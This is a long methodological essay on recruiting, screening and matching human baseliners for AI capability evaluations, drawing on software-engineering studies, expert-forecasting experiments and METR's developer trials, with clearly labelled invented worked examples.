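Every recruitment pool contains strong and weak candidates, so after choosing a pool, an evaluator still needs a rule for whom to accept. The rule can use credentials (a doctorate, a conference paper), years of work, recognition by others in the field, or measured performance on a task. Most evaluators combine several of these. OpenAI, for example, checked its PaperBench recruits' CVs and then gave them a technical test. METR's contractors averaged about five years of experience.

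Researchers in other fields have studied how well each of these predicts what a person can do. Most participants were programmers and some were life scientists. None were doing ML research, so each study's value here depends on how closely its task resembled an ML task.

### Credentials and years of work

A degree is evidence that someone once met an institution's standard, and a published paper is evidence that they contributed to work that reviewers accepted. Neither establishes what the person can do alone or has done recently. Years of work are evidence of exposure to a field's various problems, but someone with ten years of experience may have spent most of that time on one kind of problem.

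Dieste, Aranda and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality*, tested 126 programmers at four companies in Finland and Estonia and three universities in Spain and Ecuador. After some training, each person had two hours to write a program that steers an imaginary rover around a grid or one that scores a game of bowling. Automated checks produced two scores. Productivity was the share of all checks that the program passed, and quality was the share passed on the parts where the programmer had made some progress. For the 115 people with complete data, the researchers estimated how many percentage points each characteristic added when the others stayed the same:

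| Characteristic | Quality | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of programming in industry | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.5 (not significant) |
| One more year of programming in academia | +3.6 | +4.3 |
| A computer science degree | +18.8 | +14.3 (not significant) |
| Already using the same code editor | +18.5 | +17.6 |
| Taking the test at a company, not a university | +32.4 | +20.3 |

Dieste and colleagues conclude that years of experience are a poor predictor of performance. This is a good reason to distrust a requirement like "at least five years", but it doesn't show that industry experience is worthless. The 95% interval for quality runs from about −1 to +3 points per year, so ten more years could change quality by anything from −10 to +31 points. The people at companies also did much better than the students. They presumably had most of the long industry careers, so the last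 row of the table may include part of the benefit of having worked in industry at all.

A second analysis of the same data suggests that having some industry experience matters more than having a lot of it. Among the 83 people who got an ordinary specification, those with less than about seven months of industry programming averaged 19% for quality, and the rest averaged 56%. The seven-month cut-off was chosen because it separated the scores well, which probably exaggerates the gap. Still, the result supports setting a low minimum and then judging candidates on something other than years of experience.

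These were small, generic exercises that a professional should find easy. Experience may matter more in a week of ML research, where a person has to decide which experiments are worth running. The benefit of knowing the tools probably carries over, since an ML engineer who has never used the required library will lose time learning it. A recruiter can ask candidates which tools they have used in the past six months.

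### Students and professionals

The labels "student" and "professional" combine credentials and years of work, and software researchers have long argued about whether one group can stand in for the other. Most participants in their experiments are still students. According to *The Price of Using Students* (2018), only 8% of the 1,752 participants in recent experiments published in three leading journals were professionals.

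Salman, Tosun Misirli and Juristo (2015), in *Are students representatives of professionals in software engineering experiments?*, recruited 24 professionals from a multinational company and 17 graduate students in Madrid, of whom 21 and 14 attended every session. Participants first programmed in a familiar way, writing tests after the code. They then tried test-driven development, in which the programmer writes the tests first, and which neither group had used in practice. The researchers compared the resulting code on 20 measures, such as length and complexity. The professionals wrote longer but less complex methods (self-contained blocks of code) with the familiar approach, but the two groups performed similarly with test-driven development.

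Even the difference with the familiar approach may have come from the exercises. The professionals all did the same exercise with that approach, while the students each did one of four. With all the exercises included, 15 of the 20 measures differed between the groups, but only one differed when Salman and colleagues compared people who had done the same exercise. That comparison included only five to seven students, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The measures also describe how people structured their code, not whether it worked, so they can't predict which group would score higher on an ML benchmark.

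Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Empirical Software Engineering Experts on the Use of Students and Professionals* (Falessi, Juristo and colleagues, 2018) cites one study in which professionals were better at inspecting code and another in which students were better at testing it. In *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (2025), students fixed bugs better than professionals did. Falessi and colleagues also surveyed 27 researchers with long experience of such experiments. Everyone with an opinion agreed at least partly that the suitability of students depends on the context and the population, and more than three quarters agreed that a simple split between students and professionals is inappropriate. This is only expert opinion, but it is consistent with the mixed results.

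A human baseline depends on the absolute level of performance, which researchers in this debate have been least concerned about. Falessi and colleagues say it matters less whether students perform as well as professionals than whether a new technique helps both groups equally. They describe two experiments on a technique for finding faults in software documents, which raised the share of faults found from 21% to 38% for professionals and from 35% to 51% for students. The gains are almost the same, so a researcher studying the technique could use either group. This argument doesn't apply to human baselines. If an AI system found 45% of the faults, it would do better than the professionals using the technique but worse than the students using it, and an evaluator who treated the two groups as interchangeable could report either result.

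### Recognition by peers

A recommendation from a respected researcher is evidence of a candidate's reputation, which colleagues base on what they can see, such as papers, job titles and how the person talks about the work. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether reputation predicts accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 professionals in fields such as medicine, biosecurity and ecology, whose relevant experience ranged from none to 50 years. After brief introductions, participants privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do on a set of test questions. They then answered the questions by estimating five to ten quantities that the researchers could check, for example against unpublished experimental results.

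Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Self-ratings correlated with other participants' ratings at 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and people with more years of experience received higher ratings in every workshop. But the ratings did not predict accuracy well. None of the correlations between ratings and accuracy was statistically significant, and in two of the six workshops the more highly rated people made slightly less accurate first estimates.

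The workshops were small, so each one could easily have missed a modest relationship. Combining the first-round results from all six gives a correlation of about 0.19 between reputation and accuracy, just short of statistical significance. Even if that relationship is real, reputation would explain less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. The tests also had only five to ten questions, and longer ones might have revealed a stronger link. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

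Reputation may be a better guide for some ML work. Burgman and colleagues note that weather forecasters improve with experience because they find out within days whether they were right. An engineer who tunes training code also gets quick, clear feedback, and so do colleagues who see the new training time. Someone who chooses research directions may wait months for a result, and a failed project has many possible explanations. Evaluators should therefore be especially wary of relying on recommendations when the task is to judge research ideas. In most of the workshops, the group's average estimate after discussion was at least as good as that of its most highly regarded member, so several competent judges may be a better reference than a single famous judge.

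### How much individuals differ

This effort is worthwhile only if people in the same pool differ a lot. *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) traces the claim, repeated by programmers for decades, that the best of them are 28 times as fast as the worst to a 1960s experiment with 12 professionals. The slowest took 170 hours to debug a program and the fastest took 6, but the comparison mixed people who worked interactively with people who had to wait two hours for each result. Within either group, the slowest person took at most 14 times as long as the fastest. That ratio fell to 9.5 without the three people who chose assembly language, which is much more laborious.

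A ratio of slowest to fastest also tends to grow with the size of the group, since a larger group is more likely to include someone extremely slow. Prechelt therefore compared the median person in the slowest quarter with the median person in the fastest quarter, using data on 614 people from 61 experiments or parts of experiments. On most tasks, the slow quarter took two to three times as long as the fast quarter. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half.

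If ML tasks are similar, an evaluator who happened to recruit from the slowest quarter would report AI time horizons two to three times as long as one who recruited from the fastest quarter. At METR's 131-day doubling time, that difference equals four to seven months of AI progress. The true spread could well be larger, because most of Prechelt's data came from students and he suspects that working programmers vary more. The ratios also ignore quality, and some people finished sooner by doing worse work.

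An evaluator recruiting baseliners needs a simple, reliable test that predicts how well a person will do on a certain kind of task. Prechelt called for such tests and remarked that nobody seemed to be working on them any more.

### When performance defines the expert

Measured performance is the most direct evidence of skill, but it comes from one occasion and one kind of task. There is little direct evidence from ML tasks for any of the four definitions. Past performance predicted success in the Kaggle contest on energy use, where Grandmasters won medals more often than Novices, but contestants' effort varied enormously. Publication counts had no visible relationship to code quality among the 43 researchers who carried out other people's ideas.

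*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) defined experts by performance alone. The study compared nine AI models with 48 people on two challenges in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Each challenge, RPC and Secrets, was worth seven points for understanding the program. The researchers ranked participants on each challenge by score divided by time taken and used the top ten as the expert reference, rather than relying on how participants described their own expertise.

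| Average score out of 7 | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| All 48 people | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Average of these three models | 5.2 | 5.1 |

On RPC, the three-model average is a point above the 48 people as a group and a point and a half below the top ten. An evaluator could use the same data to report either that frontier AI beats human reverse engineers or that it trails human experts. The choice of comparison group matters less for GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored at least as high as the top ten on both challenges.

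The top ten's scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Doria and colleagues used the same attempts to choose the people and to measure them. Luck on a challenge made someone more likely to be in its top ten and also raised the human score, so the same ten people would probably do less well on a new challenge. On RPC, they led the average participant by 2.5 points. If they kept only 60% of that lead on a similar new challenge, they would average 5.7, and the three models would trail them by half a point instead of one and a half. Doria and colleagues also ranked participants separately for each challenge, so the two expert groups may include different people.

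Screening experts on the test itself is circular. Suppose an evaluator accepts as experts only people who score at least 6 out of 7, then reports that human experts average 6.5 on the same test. The average could not have been below 6, whoever took part, so the result mostly reflects the evaluator's rule. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing people with one task and measuring them with another. Doria and colleagues say that their top ten don't represent professional reverse engineers in general.

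### A screening procedure

The following procedure uses all four kinds of evidence but gives the most weight to performance, measured on a separate task.

1. Write the requirement before recruiting anyone. It should follow from the target population and name specific, recent work. "Has trained a language model on more than one GPU in the past year" is easier to check than "five years of ML experience", and probably more relevant. Set the pass mark for any test at the same time, since an evaluator who has already seen the scores may be tempted to adjust it.

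2. Check a work record. Ask each candidate to name one or two projects that meet the requirement and to say which parts they did themselves. For public code, the edit history usually shows who wrote what. Candidates whose work belongs to an employer can instead explain in a short call, without revealing secrets, what went wrong in a project and how they found out.

3. Set a short, paid work sample that needs the same skills as the evaluation but poses a different problem. If the evaluation is about making a training script faster, the sample could be to find out why a small image classifier isn't learning. Candidates then don't get practice on the real problem, and the evaluator doesn't select people for having already solved it. Let them use their own editor, given how much familiarity with the editor mattered in the experiments by Dieste and colleagues. Someone who hasn't seen the candidates'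 CVs should grade the results.

4. Pilot one complete task and leave it out of the results. A pilot can expose unclear instructions, faulty scoring code and people who can't work in the test environment. Most of the researchers whom Falessi and colleagues surveyed thought that students are better than professionals for improving an experiment's design. An evaluator can therefore find the worst faults with a few students before using up scarce experts' time.

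5. Record how many people fail at each stage, and why.

No study above tested whether a two-hour sample predicts performance on a 40-hour research task. Evaluators can test this by comparing their baseliners' screening scores with their final scores. If the comparison includes only people who passed the screen, it will understate how well the screen works, because their range of ability is narrow. Accepting a few people who just missed the pass mark, and reporting their results separately, would make the comparison more informative.

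### How a strict screen changes the baseline

The counts from the last step matter because a screen changes whom the baseline stands for. Here is an invented example:

| Stage | Entered | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | 90 | 30 |
| Work record | 60 | 12 |
| Work sample | 48 | 32 |
| Pilot task | 16 | 1 |

All 15 baseliners had trained a language model on several GPUs in the past year, but so had the 33 applicants who later failed the work sample. The baseline therefore represents roughly the top third of qualified applicants, not qualified applicants in general.

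The effect on a time-based baseline depends on how strict the screen is and how well it predicts speed. If the logarithms of people's working times follow a bell curve, then

$$\frac{t_{\text{screened}}}{t_{\text{all}}} = e^{-r\,i\,\sigma}$$

Here $t$ is the geometric mean time and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the log times. Prechelt's typical ratio of two to one between the slower and faster halves gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.51. The correlation between screening scores and speed on the real task is $r$, and $i$ is the average screening score of the people who pass, in standard deviations above the mean for all candidates. The value of $i$ is 0.80 if half of the candidates pass, 1.09 if a third pass, and 1.40 if a fifth pass. The table shows the resulting reduction in the baseline time.

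| Share who pass | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 12% | 19% | 34% |
| A third | 15% | 24% | 43% |
| A fifth | 19% | 30% | 51% |

If the evaluator screens candidates with a moderately good work sample (r = 0.5) and a third of them pass, the baseline time and an AI system's time horizon both fall by about a quarter. The last column shows the circular case, in which the evaluator keeps the people who were fastest on the task and reports those same times as the baseline.

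Whether a strict screen is a mistake depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. Removing two thirds of the candidates may be right if the comparison is with outstanding engineers, but if it is with ordinary working engineers, the screen should remove only people who couldn't hold such a job. The evaluator can set the pass mark by giving the work sample to ten people who already do that job competently. If four of them fail, the pass mark is too high.

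## Matching each person's specialty to the task

A candidate can pass a demanding work sample and still be a poor baseliner for a particular task, because machine learning includes many jobs that have little in common. *Specialty match* is how closely a baseliner's own research or engineering work resembles the task. Each degree of match supports a different claim, so a closer match isn't always better.

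### From the field to the exact problem

Suppose the task is to speed up one operation in a language model on a particular GPU. Baseliners get slow but working code and eight hours, and their score is how much faster their kernel runs. All four of these people could fairly call themselves ML experts:

| Degree of match | Example | What takes up the eight hours | Claim if the AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
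| Works in ML | Trains image classifiers with standard libraries | Learning to write a kernel at all | The AI beats a practitioner who has no specialist to ask |
| Works on training efficiency | Finds out why training runs are slow, but uses other people's kernels | Learning the kernel language, with a good idea of what to aim for | The AI beats the colleague who would get this job in a team without a kernel engineer |
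| Writes kernels | Has written several for other operations | Designing and testing | The AI beats a specialist on a problem new to that specialist |
| Has solved nearly this problem | Wrote the same operation for the previous version of the chip | Adapting a known solution | The AI beats someone with a head start |

If the AI loses, the order reverses. Losing to the image researcher would be strong evidence that the AI is bad at kernels, while losing to the person who wrote last year's version would be only weak evidence of that.

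Evaluators can also skip recruitment and compare agents with kernels that specialists have already published. *FastKernels* (2026) does this for 132 operations, using the kernels that production software ships. Evaluators can't tell from the code how hard the specialists tried, even when their expertise seems an excellent match for the task. *KernelShift* (2026) measured this on 79 kernels for Arm processors by comparing each expert version with plain, unoptimised code. For one common normalisation step, the expert version was only 1.3 times as fast as the plain code, and the median agent result was six times as fast as the expert version. For two kernels built around matrix multiplication, the expert versions were 25 to 29 times as fast as the plain code, and agents reached only 57% to 69% of the experts' speed. Across all 79 kernels, the agents' advantage shrank as the expert versions got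 stronger.

In *JustGoal* (2026), a general-purpose agent given only the objective and the constraints, with no specialist help, beat some maintained kernels across a range of operations. It is therefore unsurprising when an agent outperforms someone who works in ML but doesn't write kernels, and a useful baseline for this kind of task needs people who do.

### When a close match becomes prior knowledge

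Remembering the exact memory layout that made last year's version of the kernel in the task fast is closer to knowing the answer than to having a skill, such as understanding how data moves through a chip.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists and language models to predict the results of recently published experiments. One question concerned a ratio that physicists had measured in collisions of gold nuclei. An expert recalled that an earlier run of the same experiment had found about 0.4, and answered 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40. It is fair to use this answer to measure how well specialists predict results in their field, but it would be misleading as evidence of how well people reason about an unfamiliar experiment.

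Before the timed attempt, an evaluator can check whether a baseliner already knows the solution to the kernel task by giving them a short description of it and ten minutes to write down what they would try. If the note includes the change that produces most of the known speed-up, the score will mainly measure recall, and the evaluator should report it separately or find another baseliner.

A model may also have read the published kernel during training, so excluding people who know it would favour the model. To avoid this, Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal's tasks so that no solution exists online and copying the solution to a similar problem isn't enough for a high score. A specialist on a neighbouring problem can then apply their skill without already knowing the answer.

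### Choosing, assigning and preparing

Evaluators can let participants choose their tasks, as OpenAI did for PaperBench. Participants know things that a CV doesn't show, such as which topics they have kept up with. But letting them choose tends to raise the human score, and the least popular tasks may attract nobody suitable.

Self-rated expertise can also be a weak guide. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) showed 171 neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered findings, and asked which was real. The neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise for that item raised this to 66.2%, still far below the language models' average of 81.4%. Engineers can probably judge their ability to write a kernel more accurately than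 neuroscientists can judge their ability to predict a result, but the small gain is a reason to check self-ratings.

Assigning people by their record gives every task a baseliner and leaves evidence that outsiders can inspect. But records use broad labels, so "GPU programming" on a CV could mean ten years of writing kernels or one course on how to call them.

Evaluators can also pay baseliners to do preparatory reading, as TasteVal did for $476 to $1,904 per person. Reading works well when baseliners only lack knowledge, and TasteVal's didn't have to write code. It would help less with the kernel task, since an image researcher who reads about kernels for two days will still write a first kernel slowly. TasteVal paid all its baseliners to read, so we can't tell from its results how much the reading helped.

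For a kernel evaluation, it would be sensible to assign people based on their track record, let them decline tasks they consider outside their field, and pay them to write a practice kernel for a different operation.

### SciPredict's map of experts and subfields

SciPredict is a useful model for assignment by record because it documents who was eligible for what. Its 405 questions cover 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The procedure had four steps:

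1. Specialists wrote each question from a paper published after March 2025 and labelled it with a subfield.
2. The researchers recruited a separate group to answer the questions and recorded each person's specialty. About three quarters of this group had doctorates.
3. They matched the specialties to the subfields and published a table of the matches.
4. Each person answered in their assigned subfields, then answered again after reading background notes that specialists had prepared.

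Sehwag and colleagues describe the matching as rigorous and say it kept people within their area of active research. The table doesn't always support this. It lists zoology among the specialties for both particle physics and quantum physics, software engineering for immunology, and "digital technologies applied to education" for catalysis. Some of these people may have a second specialty that isn't listed. The table also doesn't give the number of questions per person, so a zoologist may have answered one particle physics question or most of them.

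The quality of the match could affect the main result. People answered about 20% of the questions correctly, and the models ranged from 14% to 26%. These are the scores by field for the experts and for Gemini 3 Pro without the background notes:

| | Physics | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 26% | 23% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% | 24% | 26% |

The model's overall lead of about five points comes almost entirely from chemistry. The chemistry questions may have been unusually hard for people, or the chemists may have been answering outside their specialties. The list for analytical chemistry alone has 17 specialties, including antimicrobial resistance and engineering physics. Publishing accuracy separately for close and loose matches would help determine which explanation is right.

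The second round of answers would also help in ML evaluations, because it can show whether a baseliner lacked a few facts or lacked skill. However, people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. The physicist who answered 0.4 repeated that answer, with nearly the same reasoning, after reading the notes. Giving the notes to a randomly chosen half of the baseliners from the start would avoid this problem.

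### Predicting the outcomes of AI experiments

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test within AI research. Each question describes two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asks which did better on a set of benchmarks. The answers come from published conference papers.

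The human baseline used 45 pairs on five topics in natural language processing: long documents, alignment, reasoning, agents and efficient models. Each topic had five researchers, for 25 in all. Each researcher had published between 2 and 90 papers, and 68% had published on their assigned topic. The rest had read widely about AI. The equivalent group in the kernel example would be a mix of people who write kernels and people who follow the literature on them.

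Participants first said whether they had read about either idea. Wen and colleagues discarded a prediction only if the person had read about both, which happened in three of 225 cases. A prediction could therefore be counted even if the person had read one of the two papers, which might have reported the comparison.

| Predictor | Correct, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts on each topic | 22 | 48.9% |
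| Best expert on each topic, joined together | 27 | 60.0% |
| Wen and colleagues' AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

The AI system was a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a paper search. Without that training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than chance.

The majority vote was also no better than chance, and the 60% isn't evidence that some of the experts had foresight, because Wen and colleagues picked the best person on each topic using the same questions that produced the score. If five people guess at random on nine questions, the best score will average about 69%. The experts also hardly agreed with one another. Their individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, but each person's vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would match it 69% of the time.

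The AI system beat the vote by only seven questions, too small a lead to be sure of. The questions were probably harder than usual, since the system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs. The experts also spent just nine minutes on each prediction. In ordinary work they would usually run a small experiment before deciding, so the test is weak evidence of how well they choose research directions when they have a budget for experiments.

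Wen and colleagues give a single combined accuracy figure for people who had published on the topic and people who had only read about it, so we can't tell from their results whether the closer match helped. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) compared specialists with other scholars in social science. They asked 73 scholars to predict which features of a paper make it more likely to discuss racial or gender inequality. The 17 who had published on these topics did about as well as the others on the simpler predictions. On one of the two harder tasks, the 17 scored 0.12 and the others −0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This difference was significant, but it was one of several comparisons, and the researchers treat it as exploratory.

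Newer work on predicting AI experiments has mostly compared models with other models or simple rules. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the two-idea test to 11,488 pairs. Ko and colleagues trained a model to predict what an ML program will print, and it was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the best general-purpose model they tried. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. None of these figures measures how a specialist would do on the same questions, and the models in the 2025 human comparison are now well out of date.

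### One expert or a composite of several

Close matching creates a problem when evaluators combine the results. Here is an invented example with four researchers, each of whom scores 1.0 in their own field and 0.5 elsewhere:

| | Kernels | Training data | Fine-tuning | Debugging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel engineer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Data researcher | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
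| Fine-tuning researcher | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Debugging specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Composite expert | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The AI's average score is higher than any one person's, but it scores below the composite on every task. An evaluator who assigned each task only to its specialist would see just the four scores of 1.0 and report that the AI trails human experts.

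If the claim is that the AI could replace one hire, the right comparison is with one person doing everything the job involves. The mix of work matters, however. If a share *s* of the job is in the person's own field, their expected score is

$$1.0 \times s + 0.5 \times (1 - s) = 0.5 + 0.5s$$

This equals the AI's 0.8 when *s* is 0.6. A kernel engineer who spends 80% of the week on kernels scores 0.9 and is still a better choice than the AI, but one who splits the week evenly across the four fields scores 0.625 and is a worse choice.

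If the claim is that the AI could replace the whole team, the composite is the better comparison, because a team can give each task to its specialist. The result also depends on the size of the team. If each of the four tasks went to whoever was best at it, two of these researchers would average 0.75 and lose to the AI, while three would average 0.875 and beat it. This assumes that one person can do each task alone. In real projects, handovers take time and colleagues catch each other's mistakes, and a composite of separate results doesn't include either effect.

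A majority vote is a poor substitute for a team. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted which version of a web page had done better in a live trial. The majority was right in only 24 of 50 cases because the experts mostly had the same mistaken intuitions. Pooling can work when people's errors differ. It raised the scholars' accuracy from 0.41 to 0.58 on one of the simpler tasks that Li and colleagues set. But a vote gives specialists and outsiders equal weight, whereas a team would normally let its kernel engineer decide questions about kernels.

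Evaluators should name the specialist for each task before anyone starts. Picking the best scorer afterwards lets luck raise the composite score, as it did in the 60% figure from Wen and colleagues. To claim anything about a single hire, evaluators also need some results from outside people's specialties. TasteVal's expert baseline combines the best attempts on different tasks, so it doesn't measure how any one baseliner would do across all eight tasks. Paying even four or five baseliners to attempt a second task in a neighboring field would give a rough idea of how far a specialist's score falls outside their specialty.

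## Who volunteers, who drops out and whose attempts are kept

A human baseline can represent a different group from the one the evaluator intended, even when the pool is good, the screening is fair and the people are closely matched to the tasks. Some people decline the invitation, some turn down a particular task, and some quit before finishing. The evaluator may then exclude some of the results.

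In an invented example, ten engineers meet the requirements for a coding task with an eight-hour limit. If all ten worked until they finished, they would take 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 14 hours. The table shows how the baseline time changes as people and results drop out of the sample. A longer baseline time makes people look slower and an AI system look better.

| What happens | Times left | Baseline (geometric mean) |
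|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes part and finishes | All ten | 5.4 hours |
| The two fastest decline because the fee is too low | 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 14 | 6.6 hours |
| The 8-hour engineer picks a different task | 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 14 | 6.5 hours |
| The two slowest run out of time, and the evaluator drops their attempts | 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.1 hours |
| The evaluator keeps only the best attempt | 4 | 4.0 hours |

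An evaluator who reported 5.1 hours would be close to the true 5.4, but only because the errors happened to cancel. Fixing just one error could make the estimate worse. If a higher fee had brought in the two fastest engineers and nothing else had changed, the estimate would have been 4.1 hours.

### Invitations and acceptances

*Self-selection* is the difference between those who choose to take part and those who could have but did not. Some of the best evidence on it comes from two METR trials of AI coding tools, which measured *uplift*, meaning how much faster people work with AI than without it. The trials didn't produce human baselines, but METR had to recruit skilled programmers for long, demanding work, as evaluators must when they collect a baseline.

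*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the first trial. The researchers looked for developers through their professional networks, on Reddit, and among contributors to popular GitHub projects. An interest survey drew 51 responses, from which the researchers selected about 20 people who were available and had contributed a lot to their project. Several dropped out early for reasons unrelated to the study, leaving 16. All 51 respondents were volunteers, and that number excludes developers who saw the invitation and ignored it.

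Recruiting through personal networks is quick, and people who know the evaluator are probably more likely to finish. They may also have stronger backgrounds than the wider population, which would make the baseline harder for an AI to beat. They may differ in less predictable ways too. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR suspects this is because its staff had in mind its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Although this difference is in opinion rather than skill, it is a reason not to assume that an evaluator's acquaintances are typical.

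People who earn the most are the least likely to accept. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and asked for at least 20 hours. An engineer who usually earns $80 an hour would gain from this, while one who earns $400 would take a large pay cut. If earnings reflect skill, a baseline recruited at that rate will lack some of the strongest people, and the AI will look better than it should. The problem is probably worse for baselines than it was for METR, because METR's developers were doing work they already wanted to do on their own projects, while baseliners work on somebody else's problem.

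Interest can make up for a low fee. METR's recruitment notice told applicants that the study could help show when AI might greatly speed up AI research, and that they might like to know whether AI speeds them up. This appeals most to people who are curious about AI. Enthusiasts often know the subject and work hard, which strengthens a baseline. But curiosity also attracts beginners, as it does in Kaggle contests, and having many of them will weaken the baseline.

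### Developers who would not work without AI

In METR's first trial, developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and Becker and colleagues randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The researchers recognised that developers who relied heavily on AI might stay away, because they would lose it for half of their work. Nobody raised this concern during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that it would probably keep them from joining a future trial.

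The second trial began in August 2025, and by then the problem was serious enough to undermine the results. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. More developers than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even though they could choose the tasks and METR would pay them. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

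Withholding a few tasks like that can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the first ten, AI appears to save 5% of the time. Across all eleven, AI would cut the total from 40 hours to 21, saving almost 48%.

METR estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. It thinks these figures are probably a lower bound on the time saved by developers in the trial, and says the data are "only very weak evidence" of how much the benefit has grown since early 2025.

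METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Based on interviews and surveys, it attributes the extra refusals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but it thinks the pay cut probably contributed. Pay fell while AI tools were improving, so the trial can't separate the two effects. To measure the effect of pay, an evaluator could randomly assign invitees different rates.

Many human baselines also restrict AI. METR banned it for its HCAST tasks, and TasteVal's experts couldn't use it to design experiments. These baselines may be losing the same people as METR's uplift trial, but the effect on the result is harder to predict. The trial lost people who expected AI to help them most, so it probably underestimated the benefit. A baseline depends on how well people work without AI. Losing heavy AI users weakens it if they are unusually capable engineers who adopt new tools early,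 but strengthens it if they are out of practice at working without AI, which Becker and colleagues consider possible. Neither trial can show which is true of the developers who stayed away, because METR has no record of how they work without AI.

METR is considering several new designs. It could give developers fixed tasks, as most baselines already do, so that they can't withhold any. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but METR expects this to increase refusals, presumably because someone could then lose AI for the whole study. The most useful idea for baselines is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay. An engineer who refuses to give up AI for a month may agree to do so for a day, but a one-day baseline can't support a claim about a month of research.

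### Unfinished work and discarded tasks

If the evaluator counts only finished work, letting people abandon a task halfway raises the human baseline in much the same way as letting them choose their tasks.

In METR's first trial, developers finished 246 tasks and left 37 unfinished. They deliberately dropped 24 of the 37, most often because the task had turned out to be too hard (11 tasks). Another five were no longer relevant, and somebody else had already done three. The other 13 unfinished tasks were ones that developers had committed to but never completed, seven without AI and six with it.

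These losses probably did little damage to the uplift estimate. The 13 were split almost evenly between the two conditions, developers said they hadn't dropped tasks because of the AI rule, and those who completed everything they had committed to showed a 21% slowdown, close to the overall 19%. Even with an even split, though, a human baseline that loses its 11 hardest tasks would understate how long the planned work takes. In the second trial, the losses were uneven. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

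Evaluators can also discard whole tasks because people failed them. For METR's set of very short tasks, Kwa and colleagues wrote 71 questions and removed those that more than one person got wrong, leaving 66. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at these short tasks. Removing the questions was reasonable, because a question that several professionals get wrong may be badly written. But some may have been fair questions that people find hard, and removing those would make human performance look more reliable than it is.

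### Counting only the successes

Kwa and colleagues calculated the lengths of HCAST tasks using only the 286 successes from about 460 attempts. (The total of 558 attempts given earlier includes RE-Bench.) The other 174 or so included failures, attempts at tasks outside the study, and attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools.

To see what this filter does, suppose five people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Three succeed, after 2, 4 and 8 hours, and two are still working when the time runs out. The geometric mean of the successes is

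$$(2 \times 4 \times 8)^{1/3} = 4 \text{ hours}$$

The two who failed would have needed more than eight hours. Counting them as exactly eight gives a minimum for the whole group:

$$(2 \times 4 \times 8 \times 8 \times 8)^{1/5} \approx 5.3 \text{ hours}$$

Counting only the successful attempts therefore makes the task look at least 24% shorter than it was for this group. If this were true of every task, AI time horizons would be too short by the same proportion. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, a 24% reduction equals about 52 days of progress.

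The median of the five results is 8 hours, no matter how much longer the last two people would have taken, so it doesn't require a guess about the failures. That is twice the 4 hours from successes alone, although with only five people either figure could easily change. The median works as long as more than half of the people succeed and the others keep trying for at least the median time.

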